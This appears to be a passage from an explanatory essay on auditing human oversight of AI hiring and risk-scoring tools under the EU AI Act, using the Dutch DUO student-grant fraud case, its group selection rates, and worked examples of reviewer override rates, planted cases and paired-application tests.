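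The argument from accountability is weaker than it appears, because the employer can be liable whether or not a recruiter approved the output. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the AI Act's lack of organisational duties may put too much of the burden on individual overseers, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They argue that deployers should define and test oversight tasks before assigning them to staff, which is close to Green's demand for evidence. An employer could also give one manager both responsibility for choosing the tool and the authority to withdraw it.

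## How can anyone check that the final decisions are fair?

Testing an AI system shows how its outputs differ between groups, but a person may change those outputs before anyone acts on them. HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, published a summary of a New York bias audit of software that checks images of candidates for signs of cheating. The audit counts candidates as selected if the software does not flag them. Recruiters then look at the images and decide who goes forward, but the audit's selection rates do not cover those decisions.

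Confirming that a person reviews the decisions does not show that they are fair either. Staff at DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, chose by hand which students to investigate for fraud, and their choices were far more uneven than the algorithm's ratings.

### Group rates before and after review

Outcome monitoring measures group differences in the final decisions. Comparing them with the differences before review shows whether reviewers narrowed or widened the gap.

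Van Bekkum's student-grant example is based on real checks by DUO. From 2012 to 2023, an algorithm scored students on type of education, age and distance from their parents' home, to find those who falsely claimed to have moved out. Staff then worked down each region's list from the highest score and chose whom to investigate. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, measured both stages using data on about 249,000 students in 2014.

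| What happened | Students with a non-European migration background, compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The algorithm rated them high-risk | 2.0 times as often |
| Staff selected them for a home visit | 6.2 times as often |
| Staff selected them, among students rated high-risk | 5.5 times as often |
| Staff selected them, among students rated low-risk | 1.8 times as often |
| They had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times as often |

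An audit of the algorithm alone would have found only the ratio of 2.0. If staff had selected high-risk students at one rate and low-risk students at a lower rate, regardless of background, the final ratio would have been at most 2.0. Score differences within each risk group may explain part of the excess, because staff started at the top of the list.

Algorithm Audit found no sign of bias by individual officials and points to the work instructions as a possible cause of the figures. The instructions excluded student housing from home visits but counted living with relatives as a reason for one.

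In the years studied, 79–85% of the students who objected to a finding of misuse had a non-European background, but objections succeeded equally often regardless of the student's origin. An agency that monitored only the success rate of appeals would have missed this imbalance.

### Separating the system's share from the reviewers'

Suppose an employer has the tool's recommendation and the recruiters' final decision for 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

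| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends | 500 (50%) | 400 (40%) | 10 points |
| Recruiters reverse a recommendation | 50 (10% of 500) | 80 (20% of 400) | |
| Recruiters reverse a rejection | 50 (10% of 500) | 30 (5% of 600) | |
| Final shortlist | 500 (50%) | 350 (35%) | 15 points |
| Final shortlist if men's reversal rates applied to everyone | 500 (50%) | 420 (42%) | 8 points |

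Recruiters' different reversal rates for women and men account for 7 points of the final 15-point gap. If they had reversed women's results at the same rates as men's, the gap would have been 8 points. Subtracting the tool's 10-point gap from the final gap understates the recruiters' share, because it attributes only 5 points to them.

The auditor could also apply the women's reversal rates to everyone. Men's final rate would then be 42.5%, and the tool and the recruiters would each account for 7.5 points of the gap. The two calculations are equally correct, so the auditor should report both. In both, the tool and the recruiters each contribute about half of the gap. Fixing only the tool would leave a gap of 7.5 points, and fixing only the review would leave 8.

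The split shows where the gap arises but not whether anyone made a mistake, so the auditor still has to reread a sample of files.

### Override rates for each reviewer

The employer can calculate the same reversal rates for each recruiter, but the numbers may be too small to detect a difference. In the example, the whole team reversed 10% of men's recommendations and 20% of women's, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce. If ten recruiters share the files equally, though, each sees about 50 recommended men and 40 recommended women. A recruiter with the team's reversal rates would then have only about a one-in-four chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

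Recruiters must also review similar files for their reversal rates to be comparable. If one recruiter handles only engineering jobs, an unusual rate may reflect the applicants rather than the recruiter. Assigning files at random solves this problem when recruiters can do each other's work.

The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases. This could help a recruiter notice a habit, but a recruiter who sees uneven figures might start reversing decisions just to balance them, which could itself be direct discrimination. Showing the recruiter the relevant files along with the figures would reduce that risk.

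Such figures are of no use if managers ignore them. According to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, DUO knew in 2010 that its staff mainly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch, but it did not examine the risk profile further. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes further warnings from employees and lawyers up to 2023, which DUO did not properly investigate.

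### Planted and paired applications

Employers can use planted cases both to train recruiters and to measure how well they catch errors. Suppose an employer plants 40 applications from qualified women whom the tool has wrongly marked down, and recruiters reinstate 22 of them. The catch rate is 55%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 69%. The employer also needs to plant some correct rejections, because a recruiter who reinstated everybody would catch every error.

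As in training, planted cases cover only the biases the employer has thought of, and recruiters may read more carefully if they know some files are tests.

A campaign group can test an employer's decisions by sending pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of a protected characteristic, such as a man's or a woman's name. Suppose it sends 200 pairs, and the employer invites both applicants in 70 pairs, neither in 90, only the man in 28 and only the woman in 12. The evidence comes from the 40 pairs with different results. If sex made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur about twice in 100 such tests.

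Pairing makes the test more sensitive. The invitation rates in this example are 49% for men and 41% for women. If 200 men and 200 women had sent unrelated applications, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 11 times in 100.

A paired test, like rerunning a file under another name, misses neutral-looking rules such as a penalty for career gaps. A test from outside also measures the combined effect of the tool and the recruiters. The employer can separate the two by recording the tool's score for each application before a recruiter sees it. Different recruiters should read the two applications in a pair, because someone who reads both may notice the resemblance.

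### Testing whether oversight works

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, so authorities will need a way to test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments.

A checklist might cover whether the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training and has a stop button. An auditor can easily check these points, but oversight can still fail when all of them are met, because they don't cover whether the overseer catches bad outputs.

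In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as different kinds of explanation. Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they require specialists, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

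One proposal is to use an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. The checklist is a sensible first step because it can reveal failures cheaply. If recruiters cannot override the tool, for example, the oversight is clearly inadequate and no experiment is needed. But a completed checklist cannot establish that oversight works, so when a tool affects thousands of people, its oversight should be tested in an experiment even if it passes the checklist. To limit the cost for small employers, the provider could run a full experiment in a typical workplace, and each employer could then use some planted cases to check whether its own staff perform similarly.

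### What pass mark would be defensible?

The AI Act sets no minimum standard. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company is allowed to justify its choices afterwards.

A fixed catch rate would be a poor standard. Suppose one employer's tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified women and recruiters catch 75% of these errors, so 5% of qualified women are still rejected. Another employer's tool wrongly rejects 4% and recruiters catch half of the errors, so 2% are still rejected. If the required catch rate were 75%, the first employer would pass and the second would fail, even though the second rejects fewer qualified women.

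A more defensible pass mark would apply to the final decisions. At a minimum, people using the tool should make no more errors, and leave no larger difference in errors between groups, than either the tool or people working alone. Otherwise the employer would do better to use only the tool or only people. The company should choose the metric and the acceptable margin before the test. It should also have to show that the result meets the standard after allowing for chance, because a recruiter who catches nine of ten planted errors may catch only 60% in the long run.

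Meeting this minimum would not make the decisions lawful. If the tool and the recruiters each discriminate badly when working alone, their combined decisions could be less discriminatory and still break equality law.

### Who can run the checks?

The provider can examine the model, and the employer can examine the decisions. Outsiders often see neither.

| Check | Provider | Employer | Outsider |
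|---|---|---|---|
| Group rates before and after review | Only before review, unless employers share their decisions | Yes, if it knows which groups applicants belong to | Only from published or disclosed figures |
| Override rates | Only if employers share their records | Yes | Only from published or disclosed figures |
| Planted cases | In a trial with volunteer recruiters | Yes | No |
| Paired applications | On the tool alone | On the tool and the recruiters | On the final decisions |

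An employer that buys a tool may have little idea how it works. The *Algorithmic bias risk management methodology* (2025), on the website of Estonia's equality commissioner, notes that an organisation may be unable to assess its risks by purely technical means. In WIDE+'s *Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025), Gemma Galdón-Clavell, who runs the auditing firm Ethicas.ai, says that recruiters have little control over third-party systems or insight into them, and that companies tend to examine the data and the model more than the impact. Employers can still measure their own final decisions without understanding the model.

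Students in the Dutch case had far less information, and Amnesty International found that this lack of transparency made it hard for them and their lawyers to challenge DUO's decisions. Courts apparently did not examine the risk profile for discrimination until October 2024, when one court annulled a decision because the student's selection had been discriminatory. The following month the education minister announced that the government would reverse all decisions based on the system and repay the students.

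### What the amended AI Act requires

Providers must follow a written plan for monitoring high-risk systems after release. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for that plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools. Deployers must monitor how the system operates, inform the provider of risks and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

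These duties concern the system, and the act does not explicitly require anyone to compare the final decisions across groups. Article 4a permits deployers to use sensitive data for bias checks but does not require them to run any.

A deployer that finds discrimination may have to report it, because the act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) explains that the market surveillance authority must then inform the public bodies that protect those rights. An employer that never measures its decisions will have less to report, so this rule could discourage employers from checking for discrimination.

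Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, which groups the system may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating it. Deployers can only predict a system's effects before they use it, so someone has to compare the fundamental rights assessment with the actual decisions later.

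Equality bodies, the public institutions that promote equal treatment and support victims of discrimination, have stronger tools. If the documents they obtain through the market surveillance authority are not enough to establish whether someone broke the law, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. But the documents companies create or keep under the act may not include final decisions broken down by group, and the test covers the system, not the people who review its outputs. Equality bodies may also have powers under other laws to question an employer directly. Two EU directives, which member states had to implement by June 2026, call for equality bodies to have the staff and technology to assess automated systems.

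Under the AI Act, people who believe that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They can ask even if a person made the final decision. The GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that giving her a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

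Such an explanation could help a rejected applicant start a discrimination claim. If she learns that she would have had an interview without her career gap, she can identify the rule to challenge. She would still need evidence about other people to show that the rule disadvantages women.

The AI Act's protections apply only to software that counts as an AI system. Amnesty International says it is unclear whether an algorithm like DUO's, which applied simple rules to three facts about each student, would qualify.

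### What the checks may be unable to settle

Employers and agencies often lack data on protected characteristics. DUO had no reliable figures on students' origins. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that earlier investigators had to rely on surnames and estimates. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then supplied totals for groups of more than ten people, so the auditors could compare groups without learning any individual student's background. To do the same, a private employer would need a lawful way to match its applicants with official records.

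Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested a method that does not need such data. Their program starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits the group in which the chosen measure of bias varies most. It then checks on separate data whether the group with the worst result differs from all other students. That group contained more vocational students, more students who lived near their parents, and more people aged 15–18 or 25–50. These traits were more common among students with a non-European background.

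This success is less impressive than it sounds because DUO's algorithm used education, age and distance, so a search for the students it flagged most often would be expected to find those same criteria. The auditors still needed national statistics to link those students to a migration background. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for experts to assess possible discrimination.

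Dividing applicants by several traits at once quickly produces groups too small to compare. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status give 80 combinations. An employer with 2,000 applicants would have an average of 25 in each, but would need 385 per group to reliably detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%. Combining several years of data helps if the tool and the jobs stay the same. Paired applications can help more, because testers can create as many as they need for a small group, as long as recruiters have time to read them.

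Outcomes for people the system does not select are usually unknown. DUO's random sample was too small to show whether misuse was more common in one group than another. By the same sample-size formula, distinguishing a misuse rate of 4% from one of 2% would require about 1,140 random home visits in each group, and about 97% of the visits would be to students who had done nothing wrong. An employer that wants to learn how rejected applicants would have performed faces a similar problem.

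Even with good data, the choice of metric can change the verdict. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as Dutch students to be selected for a visit, and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that, once selected, they were about half as likely as Dutch students to have a visit that found nothing. A defender of the checks could cite this as evidence that staff chose well, but only if the findings of misuse are sound, and there is reason to doubt them. According to Erasmus Magazine, DUO sometimes relied on a few conversations with neighbours, and it lost one in four of the court cases that students brought.

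An organisation should choose its main metric before it sees the results, and publish the underlying counts so that others can calculate the alternatives.
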